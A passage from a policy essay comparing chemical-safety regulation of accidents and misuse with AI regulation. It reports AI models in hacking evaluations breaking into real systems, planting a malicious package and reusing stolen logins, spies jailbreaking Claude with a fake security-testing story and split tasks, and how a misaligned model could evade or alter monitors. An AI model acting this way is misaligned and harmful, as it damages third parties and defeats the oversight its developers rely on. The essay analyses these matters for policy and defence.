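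The best reply came from commenters on his post, who pointed out that engineers use "accident" without excusing anyone. President Carter's commission on the accident at Three Mile Island blamed many people, and the public blames Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents. One commenter added that "structural" may excuse developers even more, because it implies that no particular company did wrong. Another found the distinction useful for newcomers, who tend to assume that the danger comes from bad people using AI and need to hear that a model might do something its makers never wanted.

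Krueger answered that his main objection was to treating the two as the only options. He is right about that, and the commenters are right about how engineers use the word. The law has long had terms for the conduct that worries him. Negligence is failing to take reasonable care, and recklessness is knowingly taking a serious risk. The courts in Bhopal and Toulouse convicted people of negligence over events that nobody had proved to be deliberate. A regime for AI accidents can also hold people responsible for negligence, as long as its drafters do not assume that nobody is at fault when harm is unintended.

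### Models that broke out of a test

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. In each test, the model had to find secret information on another machine in a fictional network. It was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment, which an outside company had built, was misconfigured and had internet access. Anthropic attributed the misconfiguration to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

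The models behaved differently from one another once they reached the real internet. Claude Opus 4.7 noted that its target was a real company, which happened to share a name with the fictional one, but carried on. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that the system it had entered was real. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, where 15 real systems installed it in less than an hour. It then used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

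Anthropic's July account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), described the first three cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had been misinformed, and their reasoning repeatedly referred to a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that judgement in September, after its researchers reran Mythos 5 from various points in the record and added hints that the systems were real. The model became more willing to acknowledge possible harm but mostly kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to reckless pursuit of the task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It also regrets relying on Claude's own statements to infer its beliefs.

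Even with complete transcripts, the developer needed about six weeks to decide what kind of accident it had. It did not have to consider whether the incidents were misuse, because only its own staff and contractors were involved.

The victims were in a worse position. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything. Hugging Face detected the intrusion by OpenAI's models that month and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Cameron notes in *The five-day gap* that the company believed for five days that it was under criminal attack. OpenAI then announced that its own models were responsible. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The law professor Peter Salib told Lawfare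 that OpenAI had not known of its models' involvement until Hugging Face got in touch. For those five days, nobody had enough information to choose between an accident office and a misuse office.

### Spies with a cover story

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a case of deliberate misuse. A group that the company says was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, government agencies and chemical manufacturers. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them.

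Claude's training should have made it refuse, so the spies pretended to work for legitimate security firms and said they were testing defences. They also split the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless. Their story was similar to the one in the 2026 tests, where the model was supposedly attacking a practice target, except that the spies were lying and the testers were mistaken. A log of the model's actions might look similar in both cases, so an investigator would have to look at the people behind the instructions to tell the cases apart.

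This makes incidents harder for a developer to classify when a customer is involved. Security firms hire people to break into their clients' systems, and those people would send many of the same requests as a spy. Anthropic became suspicious because the activity went on for so long, and it took ten days to map the extent of the operation.

### Which chemical rules would have caught them?

A Seveso-style accident regime would have had a good chance of preventing the 2026 test incidents. The developer would have had to show in advance how a model might get out of a test and what would stop it. An inspector could have checked the main safeguard simply by trying to open a web page from the test machine. Anthropic itself lists checking the internet connections beforehand and monitoring the tests live among the measures that could have helped.

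Misuse rules would probably not have covered these incidents. CFATS addressed threats from intruders, thieves and disloyal staff, none of whom were involved here. Anthropic found that the filters it uses to stop customers from hacking would have blocked all three of the incidents it examined closely, but it had switched them off for the tests, which were meant to measure what the models could do without them. A regulator concerned only with malicious customers would have had little reason to object, because no customers were involved.

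Among chemical laws, the EU's regulation on explosives precursors fits the spying campaign most closely. It requires sellers to check a business customer's identity, trade and intended use, and to report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. The spies' cover story was like a false explanation for buying fertiliser. A state-sponsored group could probably pass the customer checks with forged documents, so the duty to report suspicious activity would have been more useful. An accident inspector would have found little to correct beforehand, because the connection was meant to be open and the model was mostly doing what its users wanted. CFATS-style guards would not have helped either, since nobody stole the model.

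Each case therefore fits one of the chemical regimes fairly well, but only someone who already knows the facts can tell which one. This supports writing separate duties in advance, but not making companies or victims choose the right office before they report.

### Intent, outcome or capability

Criminal law depends heavily on intent, and the 2026 incidents have shown how poorly that suits AI models. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, reports that some legal experts expect any criminal case to face an extremely high burden, because there is no evidence that anyone designed the models to break into other networks. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, are more open to a criminal case. The main US anti-hacking law covers a person who intentionally enters a computer without permission and recklessly causes damage, and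 they argue that running a capable hacking model with its safeguards off could count as reckless.

They cite the conviction of Robert Morris, who in 1988 released a self-copying program that spread through university and military computers and disrupted them without further direction from him. But Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, even if he did not mean to damage them, whereas Anthropic thought its tests were sealed. Recklessness about damage may not be enough to convict if nobody intended the entry, and no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system is the intruder.

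The lawyers also advise companies to record each decision to reduce a safeguard, along with the risk assessment behind it and who approved it, because this record can help rebut a charge of recklessness. A Seveso safety report serves a similar purpose, but the regulator reads it before any accident happens.

Intent is also a poor trigger for reporting. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) shows that state AI laws might not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. Because the break-in injured nobody, a duty to report would have depended largely on whether the models had deceived OpenAI. A company would have to finish an investigation to answer that question, even though the report ought to start the investigation.

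The proposed federal AI Kill Switch Act has a different flaw. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, it would require reports only of events outside "structured testing", even though its sponsors cited the Hugging Face break-in as an example of the danger when they introduced the bill. The break-in happened during a test, as did all four of Anthropic's incidents. The draft dates from three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, which may explain the mismatch.

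An intent trigger also benefits whoever can shape the account of what happened. Union Carbide had an obvious interest in blaming the Bhopal disaster on sabotage, and an AI developer might prefer to blame a clever criminal than its own unsafe model. Those involved may instead present deliberate misuse as an accident if the accident regulator investigates less thoroughly than the police.

The law should use different triggers for different purposes. Capability should determine who has duties before anything goes wrong, as the quantity of a dangerous chemical determines it under the Seveso Directive. This would have covered both the Claude models that the spies used and Anthropic's internal research model, which had no customers to check. Capability is hard to measure and the thresholds will sometimes be wrong, but a regulator can test it in advance, which is not possible for a future customer's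 intentions.

Outcomes should determine what companies report and what officials investigate, and these should include near misses and intrusions that hurt nobody. One workable test would be whether a model entered a system without the system owner's permission and took data or login details, or ran code there. The Hugging Face break-in, the successful intrusions of the 2025 campaign and Anthropic's cases would all seem to meet this test, and a company could apply it on the first day. Arnold and Llerena would go further and base reporting on whether an event is likely to change what the government or the public knows about the risks. Their test better describes the purpose of reporting, but a company's lawyers would find it harder to apply at short notice.

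Intent should matter later, when prosecutors decide whom to charge and courts decide how severely to punish. Whether victims receive compensation should not depend on it, and a developer should not escape a negligence claim just because a criminal was also involved. Companies that check customers still have to ask about purpose, but they can rely on what the customer declares and whether the evidence fits. The Chemical Weapons Convention treats a plant's stated use of its chemicals in much the same way.

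A reporting duty triggered by an outcome works only if somebody notices the outcome. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January 2026, but the company's first search, of about 141,000 test records, missed it. The company found it in August while gathering records for METR, an outside evaluation group, and then widened the search to 481 million records. A reporting duty for AI therefore needs to include a duty to keep and search such records, because the company may be the only one able to discover an incident.

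## Do the same safeguards work against both?

A company that has to prevent both accidents and attacks would like to pay for only one set of safeguards. Whether one set is enough depends on how each safeguard works.

Imagine a plant that pumps ammonia into a tank. Three barriers protect the tank against overfilling: an alarm, a valve that closes by itself, and an overflow pipe to a spare tank. Each fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, the chance that a mistake during filling causes a spill is

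$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

or one in a thousand. Now suppose an employee wants a spill. He silences the alarm, jams the valve, closes the overflow pipe and starts the pump. The chance of a spill is now close to 1, and the three barriers have cost him a few minutes.

How much this matters depends on how often such a person appears. Suppose staff make ten filling mistakes a year, a saboteur appears once in fifty years, and spilling a full tank does 100 units of damage. Accidents then do an average of 10 × 0.001 × 100 = 1 unit of damage a year, and sabotage does 0.02 × 100 = 2. The table compares some ways to reduce this damage, assuming it is proportional to tank size.

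| Design | Accidents | Sabotage | Total damage a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three barriers | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Four barriers | 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Three barriers, tank half the size | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Half-size tank, twice as many filling mistakes | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The fourth barrier cuts accident damage by 90 per cent but total damage by only 30 per cent, because the saboteur disables it along with the other three. The smaller tank halves the damage from both accidents and sabotage. Even if staff have to fill it twice as often and make twice as many mistakes, it still reduces total damage slightly more than the fourth barrier does. An accident regulator who looked only at the accident column would choose the fourth barrier, because it prevents more accident damage.

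Barriers can also fail together by accident. If all three run on the same electricity supply, and one filling mistake in a hundred happens during a power cut, the chance of a spill rises from 0.001 to about 0.011. A backup generator removes most of that added risk, but the saboteur can switch it off too.

### Holding less, and splitting it up

EPA sorts safeguards into four kinds, some of which are harder to defeat deliberately than others. Procedural measures are rules for staff, such as a limit on how full a tank may be. Active measures, such as alarms and gas detectors, need power or moving parts. Passive measures, such as dikes and blast walls, need neither. Inherently safer design includes keeping less of a hazardous chemical, replacing it with a safer one, storing it under milder conditions and simplifying the process. An insider can ignore a rule or switch off an alarm. Breaching a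 dike takes more effort, and a chemical that has been removed from a site can't be released there.

Storing less of a dangerous chemical is the best example of a safeguard that works against both accidents and misuse. It also works when the cause is disputed. Investigators still disagree about how water got into the tank at Bhopal, but a tank holding less methyl isocyanate would have released less gas whether the water got in by accident or sabotage.

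Splitting a stock among several places is different because it can raise the expected total damage, even though it makes each possible disaster smaller. Suppose a company divides forty tons of ammonium nitrate equally among four depots in similar towns. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows roughly with the cube root of the quantity, so an explosion of ten tons reaches about 63 per cent as far as one of forty and covers about 40 per cent of the area. But if each depot is as likely to catch fire as the original one, there are four times as many fires, and the expected total damage rises by about 60 per cent.

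Splitting the stock is even worse as a safeguard against theft. If a thief has a 10 per cent chance each year of breaking into any one depot, the chance of a break-in at one or more of the four is $1 - 0.9^4$, or about 34 per cent. Each depot would still hold ten times the 2,000 pounds at which CFATS started counting packaged fertiliser. Dividing the stock with concrete walls on one site, as Germany requires for some ammonium nitrate, avoids most of this added risk because the company still has only one site to guard.

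Reducing the hazard at its source is therefore good advice for both accidents and misuse when it means owning less hazardous material, but it is unclear whether moving the same amount around helps.

### The American dispute over safer design

EPA has changed its position on inherently safer design several times. In 1995 it asked for comments on requiring such design but did not require it. In 2017 it told refineries, chemical plants and paper mills to analyse safer alternatives, but it withdrew that duty in 2019, before most of the 2017 rule had taken effect. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2024) restored the duty in a stronger form.

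The 2024 rule requires refineries and chemical plants with processes in RMP's strictest category to look for safer technologies when they analyse their hazards. Some of them must also assess whether an inherently safer design would be practicable, and then adopt at least one practicable measure: sites within a mile of another such plant, refineries that use hydrofluoric acid to make petrol components, and sites that have had a reportable accident since their last hazard analysis.

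That measure can be an inherently safer design, a passive measure, or a combination of alarms and procedures that reduces the risk at least as much. This flexibility is sensible for accidents. But a set of alarms can reduce the risk of overfilling as much as a smaller tank would and still give no protection against an employee who switches them off. A rule that also covered misuse would have to compare the options once for accidents and again for misuse.

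In February 2026 EPA proposed to cut most of this back. *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) would require an analysis only for new processes, and would remove the duties to assess practicability and adopt a measure. The main reason is cost. Adopting the measures would cost $168.7 million a year, out of $256.9 million for the whole 2024 rule. Accidents at the affected sites did about $278 million of measurable damage a year between 2014 and 2023, so the measures would have to prevent about 60 per cent of that damage to pay for themselves, or about 75 per cent if the cost of the analysis is included. EPA knows of no data suggesting that they would prevent even half.

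This is a serious objection, but the calculation includes only damage from reported accidents. If deliberate releases did another $100 million of damage in an average year, counting rare catastrophes, and the same measures prevented the same share of it, the break-even point would fall from 75 to about 55 per cent. Nobody knows the true figure for attacks, and it may be close to zero. Still, analysing accidents and attacks together has a real advantage, because a measure that works against both can look too expensive to a regulator that counts only one.

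EPA mentions malice when arguing against the practicability assessment. It argues that the best design depends on whether the engineer has in mind technological failures, natural disasters, human errors or "acts of malfeasance". Analysing the same process for different causes could give "different, and perhaps contradictory, results", so a company would not know what counts as practicable. A change can also shift risk elsewhere, for instance by introducing an unfamiliar chemical.

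The four depots and the fence that slows both thieves and fire crews show that EPA has a point. However, EPA gives no example of its own, and its argument is weakest for the measures the rule was mainly about. Using less of a poison, or replacing it with something milder, usually helps whether the danger comes from corrosion, a flood or a saboteur. The same difficulty would affect the analysis of new processes, which EPA wants to keep. Engineers can record contradictory results and choose between them, as they already do when a design that suits an earthquake zone does badly in a flood.

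### The opponents' reply

*Rulemaking Comments of the Attorneys General* (2026), from 19 states, the District of Columbia and Harris County, Texas, asks EPA to withdraw the proposal. It argues that most of the danger is in ageing plants, whose owners have a financial incentive to keep repairing old equipment. The 2024 rule would make companies analyse 4,429 existing processes, while the proposal would cover about 350 new ones a year. The attorneys general call this a 92 per cent cut, which exaggerates a little because new processes would add up over time, but the old plants would never have to do the analysis.

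EPA's alternative is to focus on sites that have had accidents and to demand safer technology through enforcement. The attorneys general object that this means waiting until somebody gets hurt. *EPN Comments on Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), by a group of former EPA staff called the Environmental Protection Network, adds that in 2020 EPA had about 35 qualified inspectors for more than 11,000 sites. EPA usually aimed to inspect 3 per cent of the sites a year, and at that rate it would take about 33 years to reach them all.

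Neither reply addresses the argument about malice, although it has a good answer. A plant's accident record helps predict future accidents, because poorly maintained plants tend to have several, but it hardly helps predict attacks. A saboteur has no reason to prefer a plant with a history of leaks, and might well choose one that has a clean record but is next to a school. A regulator that waits for accidents before asking for safer designs therefore gives up much of the protection those designs offer against misuse.

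Hydrofluoric acid poses the same problem. EPA found that sites using it had about 0.03 reportable accidents per site per year, fewer than sites using phosgene and several other chemicals. But refineries have had near misses. In 2015 debris from an explosion in Torrance, California, narrowly missed two tanks containing the acid, and in 2018 an explosion in Superior, Wisconsin, scattered debris near another. The refinery in Philadelphia that exploded in 2019 had told EPA that a worst-case release could affect more than a million people, according to a news report quoted in Earthjustice's *Comments of Utah Physicians for a Healthy Environment* (2026). Debris from an accident would hit a tank only by chance, but an attacker would target the tank deliberately.

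However, replacing the acid can cost a refinery as much as $900 million, and six of the 43 refineries concerned accounted for 89 per cent of the accident costs. EPA can reasonably argue for concentrating on those six to prevent accidents, but that argument does not apply to attacks.

There is little evidence that a duty to analyse safer technology reduces accidents. In 2019 EPA found that places with similar duties did not have lower accident rates than the country as a whole. It later decided that New Jersey, which has one of the best-known programmes, had too few accidents to support a conclusion either way. Oklahoma and other states support EPA's proposed revisions, calling the duties "unproven" and saying that reportable releases have fallen by more than 70 per cent since 2004 (State of Oklahoma, 2026). EPA cites a fall from 147 accidents in 2014 to 81 in 2023. The Environmental Protection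 Network notes that those figures predate the 2024 duties and so cannot show whether the duties work. The Chemical Safety Board called the proposal "a significant step backward", according to Safety+Health's *EPA's proposed chemical safety revisions would 'hinder' good practices, safety board says*.

The 2024 rule also gives employees the authority to stop dangerous work and a way to report unsafe conditions. Accident prevention depends on trusting workers in this way, since they are often the first to notice a problem. This can conflict with security, which tends to limit what any one worker can do alone. An anonymous reporting line serves both aims, because an employee can use it to report a leaking valve or a colleague who has been photographing the locks. The proposal would remove much of this part of the rule, mainly to reduce paperwork.

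The proposal does not appear to have been made final by early December. Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), a law firm's summary from August, reported about 31,000 public comments and forecast a decision late in the year. Earthjustice's *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention* still described the changes as a proposal on 24 September. Until a final rule is issued, the 2024 duties remain law, and companies must comply with most of them by 10 May 2027.

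### Sorting the safeguards for AI

AI developers have safeguards of both kinds too.

| Safeguard | Against accidents | Against misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Not training a hazardous capability | Yes | Yes |
| Securing the model's weights | Yes, if the model might copy itself elsewhere | Yes, against thieves |
| Monitoring | Yes, if it covers what the model does | Yes, if it covers what users ask for |
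| Misuse filters | Occasionally | Yes |
| Checks on users | No | Yes |
| Alignment training | Yes | Only if the model recognises the harm |

Not training a capability into a model is the closest equivalent to holding less of a chemical. A model that cannot hack is little use to a bank robber, and it would not have broken into Hugging Face either. Models' limited abilities already provide much of the protection against accidents. In October 2026 METR, an outside evaluation group, tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in Anthropic's models had been low, but mainly because of the limits on what the models could do.

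Hazardous AI capabilities are hard to separate from useful ones. A company can replace hydrofluoric acid and still make petrol, but a model that cannot find security flaws cannot help anyone fix them. Detailed knowledge of how to make a virus more contagious is easier to leave out, because few customers would miss it. Leaving it out helps mostly against misuse, though, since a model is unlikely to make a virus by accident during unrelated work.

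Monitoring can catch both accidents and misuse only if the developer looks for both. A system that scans customers' messages for questions about nerve agents may miss a model that deletes a customer's files without being told to. Both kinds of monitoring can use the same records, but each needs its own alarms.

Alignment training, which aims to make a model pursue the goals its developer intended, mainly prevents accidents. It can also prevent misuse if it teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, but spies got around this training by telling Claude that they were testing defences. Conversely, filters meant to prevent misuse may also prevent accidents. Those that Anthropic built against dishonest customers could have stopped at least three of its 2026 test incidents. A regulator should therefore record what a safeguard stops as well as why the developer built it.

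The barrier example applies to AI in two ways. Suppose three filters each miss one harmful request in ten, independently, so that one in a thousand gets past all of them. That is good protection against a customer who asks once. But an attacker with a program that rephrases the request can try a thousand times, and the chance that at least one version gets through is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

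He does not need to disable anything. Blocking his account after twenty attempts would cut his chance to about 2 per cent, unless he opened more accounts. Checks on users would be useful against that.

A misaligned model can be more like the insider. Suppose a developer relies on alignment training, a monitor and a sealed test environment, and each fails one time in ten. The risk that all three fail together is one in a thousand only if the failures are independent. If the training fails in a way that leaves the model trying to avoid oversight, the model will look for ways around the monitor and out of the test environment. If it also writes software for the company, it may be able to change the monitor's code. The real risk could then be much closer to one in ten than to one in a thousand. The developer would need protection that the model cannot alter, such as a monitor on a separate system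 and a rule that two people approve changes to it. Security engineers use the same precautions against disloyal staff, so here a safeguard against misuse is also the right one against accidents.

### Pausing, and keeping models inside

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced safeguards of both types. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei said the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

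The six-week training delay protects against both accidents and misuse while it lasts, because a model that has not been trained cannot cause accidents or be stolen or misused. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Smaller-scale research continues at Anthropic, and other companies can carry on with their work. The delay's value therefore depends mostly on how Anthropic uses the time. Better security for the weights would help against both accidents and misuse, while better alignment training would mainly prevent accidents.

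The pause on general release guards almost entirely against misuse. It keeps a new model away from criminals, but the model still runs inside the company. The 14-day wait offers some protection against accidents there, at least if staff use the time to test the model.

Some people at the companies would go further. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many employees of both companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. It said those models are far more powerful than the public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

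Keeping a model internal would greatly limit misuse by the public, but it would do little about accidents inside the company. The Hugging Face break-in, for instance, did not depend on any customer having access to the model. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Misuse would also still be possible, since an employee could abuse the model or a spy could steal it. If a company uses its best model on its own research and computer systems, keeping it internal may even increase the damage from an accident, because the model has access to more.

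Requiring approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, works well as a check on misuse but comes too late to prevent accidents during internal use. Requiring tests before internal use, as in the SAFE AI Act, deals better with accidents. A joint law should require a different test at each point.

### Measuring each risk

A regulator also needs to know whether a safeguard has worked, and tests for misuse and accidents measure different things. To measure misuse, researchers usually ask how much a model adds to what people could do anyway. Hong and colleagues did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models of mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. The quantity of interest in such a trial is

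$$\text{uplift} = p_{\text{with AI}} - p_{\text{without AI}}$$

where each $p$ is the share of people who succeed. The comparison is essential, because a novice who succeeds with a model's help might have managed with a textbook.

The result is reassuring about the models and novices tested, but a trial of this size can miss important effects when few people succeed. Suppose 4 of 77 people completed the tasks without AI and 8 of 76 with it. The success rate would be twice as high with AI, but a difference of four people could easily be due to chance. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists or the much stronger models of late 2026. Repeating it for each new model would be slow and expensive, since it needs a laboratory and more than a hundred volunteers.

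An accident regulator would count a model's unauthorised actions on ordinary tasks. This requires no comparison group, since a break-in is bad even if another program might have done the same. Computers can run thousands of these tests overnight, but serious accidents may be too rare to show up in them. Anthropic's first search found three break-ins in about 141,000 test records, or one in 47,000. If that were the true rate, a tester who ran 3,000 tasks would have about a 94 per cent chance of seeing none. A model might also behave better when it recognises a test, whereas the novices in a laboratory trial have good reason to try their best.

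The same model can therefore do well on one kind of test and badly on the other. It might give novices no measurable help with biology but still break into a server once in every few thousand tasks, or it might never act without permission but be very good at teaching someone how to poison people. A developer that removed hacking material from its training data would have to run both kinds of test to find out whether the change had reduced both risks or only one.

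## Can one regime be both open and secret?

A regulator that has tested a model or inspected a fertiliser depot has to decide who may read the results. Neighbours, firefighters and other operators can use them to prevent or survive accidents, but attackers can use them too.

These readers mostly want different facts, which narrows the conflict between openness and secrecy. The table shows roughly who would use each kind of information about a chemical plant.

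| Information | Neighbours | Fire crew | Other operators | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the plant holds and how to behave in an accident | Yes | Yes | A little | A little |
| How far the worst release would spread | Yes | Yes | A little | Yes |
| Exact quantities and tank positions | A little | Yes | No | Yes |
| Causes of past accidents | A little | A little | Yes | A little |
| Camera positions and patrol times | No | No | No | Yes |

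Keeping patrol times secret costs the neighbours nothing. The worst-case estimates are much harder, because the neighbours and the attacker want the same figure.

### An American rule that keeps changing

The 1999 law that kept worst-case estimates off the internet still lets people read them on paper in federal reading rooms. According to EPA, a visitor can ask for up to ten plants a year anywhere in the country, plus every plant whose danger zone reaches the planning district where she lives or works. The limit makes it hard to compare plants but fairly easy to look up a particular refinery, which takes an afternoon. About 11,500 sites come under RMP, according to EPA's *Fact Sheet* on its latest proposal, so reading all the estimates at ten a year would take more than a thousand years.

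In a 2000 assessment, EPA found that publishing risk plans would probably make accidents fewer and less severe. A Justice Department assessment the same year found that collecting facts in one place helps criminals choose a target, even if each fact is already public. Both findings could be right, in which case publishing the plans would reduce accidents but also help criminals.

In 2017 EPA required companies to give information such as chemical names and accident history to any member of the public who requested it, wherever they lived, within 45 days. EPA repealed the duty in 2019, before companies had to comply, because it had "underweighted security concerns". It cited the Justice Department's assessment and objected that the 2017 rule would let people collect the information anonymously and in a more consolidated form.

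In 2024 EPA restored the duty to give information on request to people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of a plant. It chose that distance because 90 per cent of worst-case toxic releases would do their damage within six miles. Companies must record who asked and keep the record for five years. A criminal could pretend to work nearby, but the police would have a name to check. EPA also opened a public database that includes most of the risk plans but not the worst-case estimates.

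In February 2026, alongside its cuts to the safer-technology duties, EPA proposed to drop the companies' duty to answer requests for information and rely on the database instead. The database would list each site's chemicals, safety data sheets, accident history, emergency contacts and scheduled exercises. It would have no map, and people could search it only by county or site name. EPA estimates that the information duties cost companies $12.8 million a year. It also asked for comments on taking the database offline permanently.

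The reversals of 2019, 2024 and 2026 each followed a change of party in the White House. No company has yet had to answer a request under either version of the duty, since the 2024 version does not apply until May 2027. Both sides' claims about the duty's effects are therefore untested.

The 2026 proposal also fits poorly with EPA's reasons in 2019, because a national database that anyone can search without giving a name is both anonymous and consolidated. Removing the map does little to change that, since a short program could search all of the country's 3,100 or so counties and map the results. But residents near a county line may not think to search the next county, where the nearest plant might be. Limiting the number of searches per person would address the Justice Department's worry more directly, though people would then have to identify themselves.

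### No attacks since the 1970s?

In 2024, EPA defended openness partly by arguing that no industry now under RMP had suffered an intentional event since the 1970s. This seems to go further than the evidence behind it, a database researchers had compiled of 84 intentional incidents in the chemical and petrochemical industries. By EPA's own account, the database showed no *terrorist* event at North American process plants after the 1970s, excluding transport and pipelines. Intentional events also include sabotage by people who aren't terrorists, such as a disgruntled worker who opens a valve.

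The fertiliser company in West, Texas, had filed a risk plan for its ammonia, and federal investigators have held since 2016 that somebody set the fire there deliberately. EPA's statement can be correct only if those investigators are wrong, which is possible, or if a fire that started outside the ammonia process does not count.

Even a clean record would be limited evidence. If attacks happened at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ a year, the chance of seeing none in 45 years would be

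$$P(\text{none}) = e^{-45\lambda}$$

If catastrophic attacks happened once every 15 years on average, the chance of having seen none would be about 5 per cent, so a rate that high is unlikely. At one every 45 years, the chance would be about 37 per cent, so the record is quite compatible with a catastrophic attack every few decades. For most of the period, the public also could not look up risk plans online, so the absence of attacks is weak evidence about what would happen under open access.

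The evidence for the benefits of openness has a similar weakness. EPA cites a 2020 research review, updated in 2025, which found that informing people before a disaster improves their knowledge and their intention to act. That is encouraging, but it does not show that fewer people die. The studies EPA cited in 2017 do not show this either. They concerned property markets and the allocation of resources to emergency planning.

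The disagreement depends on whether openness prevents more harm from accidents than it adds from attacks. Suppose, for illustration, that openness prevents one of 100 accidents a year but raises the rate of attacks from one every 45 years to one every 30, which is one extra attack every 90 years. Openness would prevent 90 accidents in that time, so it is worth it unless an average attack does more harm than 90 average accidents. Most accidents are small, so an attack on a chlorine tank in a city could easily do that much harm, while setting fire to a remote storage yard would not. This difference supports publishing most of what EPA now proposes to publish and restricting the worst-case estimates for the most dangerous plants.

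### Europe before and after 2015

The Seveso Directive makes openness the default. Basic facts about every site must be permanently available to the public, including online. People who could be affected by an accident at an upper-tier site must receive safety instructions at least every five years without having to ask. Anyone can request the safety report and the inventory of dangerous substances.

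The exceptions come from the EU's general law on environmental information. An authority can refuse a request if disclosure would harm public security, national defence or commercial confidentiality, among other grounds, but it must interpret these grounds narrowly and weigh them against the public interest. If parts of a safety report are too sensitive, the operator supplies an edited version, such as a non-technical summary. The directive provides for both openness and secrecy in one law, and leaves member states to decide what to withhold.

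France changed what it made public about chemical sites after the summer of 2015, when attackers struck two of them within three weeks. At Saint-Quentin-Fallavier, a driver who already made deliveries to the site rammed his van into gas cylinders. At Berre-l'Étang, somebody set off explosions in two storage tanks at a petrochemical plant. The driver had little need of a public register to find his target, since he already knew the site from his work.

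In November 2017 the French government nevertheless instructed officials to sort information about hazardous sites by sensitivity. Anyone could still see the basic facts. Neighbours and others with a legitimate interest could consult more sensitive material under controlled conditions, but not the most sensitive details. This system resembles the American reading rooms but covers far more than worst-case estimates.

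The harm from restricting information became a public issue in September 2019, when a fire burned thousands of tonnes of chemicals at the Lubrizol plant in Rouen and a neighbouring warehouse. Residents under the smoke waited five days for officials to publish a list of what had burned at Lubrizol. Secrecy was probably only part of the reason, since the warehouse's records were poor. In 2020 France required operators to keep an up-to-date inventory, with a simplified version for the public. That is a sensible correction, because parents want to know what their children have been breathing, and a list of burned chemicals is of little use to a terrorist.

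### When the model can read the report

AI companies also publish edited accounts of their risks. The public version of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has an appendix on how the company monitors what its models do internally. Anthropic acknowledged that the monitoring misses some use of its models as agents and can be disabled in simple ways, but it gave details of these weaknesses only in the private version. Anthropic wanted to keep the details out of search indexes and training data, according to the security blog ai.rud.is (2026).

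A published report on an AI monitor's weaknesses could end up in a future model's training data, and if that model were misaligned, it could learn what the monitor fails to detect. Chemical accident rules do not face this problem, because publishing an inspection report about a corroded valve does not make the valve more dangerous. Preventing AI accidents may therefore require some secrecy even when there is no human attacker, so a government could not simply make an AI accident regime open and a misuse regime secret.

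Because of this secrecy, outsiders cannot tell how serious the weaknesses are. A reader of the public version learns that the monitoring has gaps, but not where they are or how easily a model could exploit them. Outside testers can find out more. According to ai.rud.is, a METR employee who spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system in February and March found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Reading the private version is a weaker check than testing. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of it for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call relatively lightweight. They relied solely on Anthropic's report and did not have the fuller access that the company announced for independent evaluators that month.

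Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut parts of it, but did neither. It did redact material the following month, when METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR said it could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers go faster.

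This is closer to a trade secret than to a security secret. Anthropic could reply that helping competitors speed up is itself dangerous. It may be right, but the argument also suits its business. A regulator should make companies give a reason for each redaction, so that readers can tell whether it conceals a weakness in a monitor or information that would help competitors.

Redaction can also make a true statement misleading. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August estimate. The company told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators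 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

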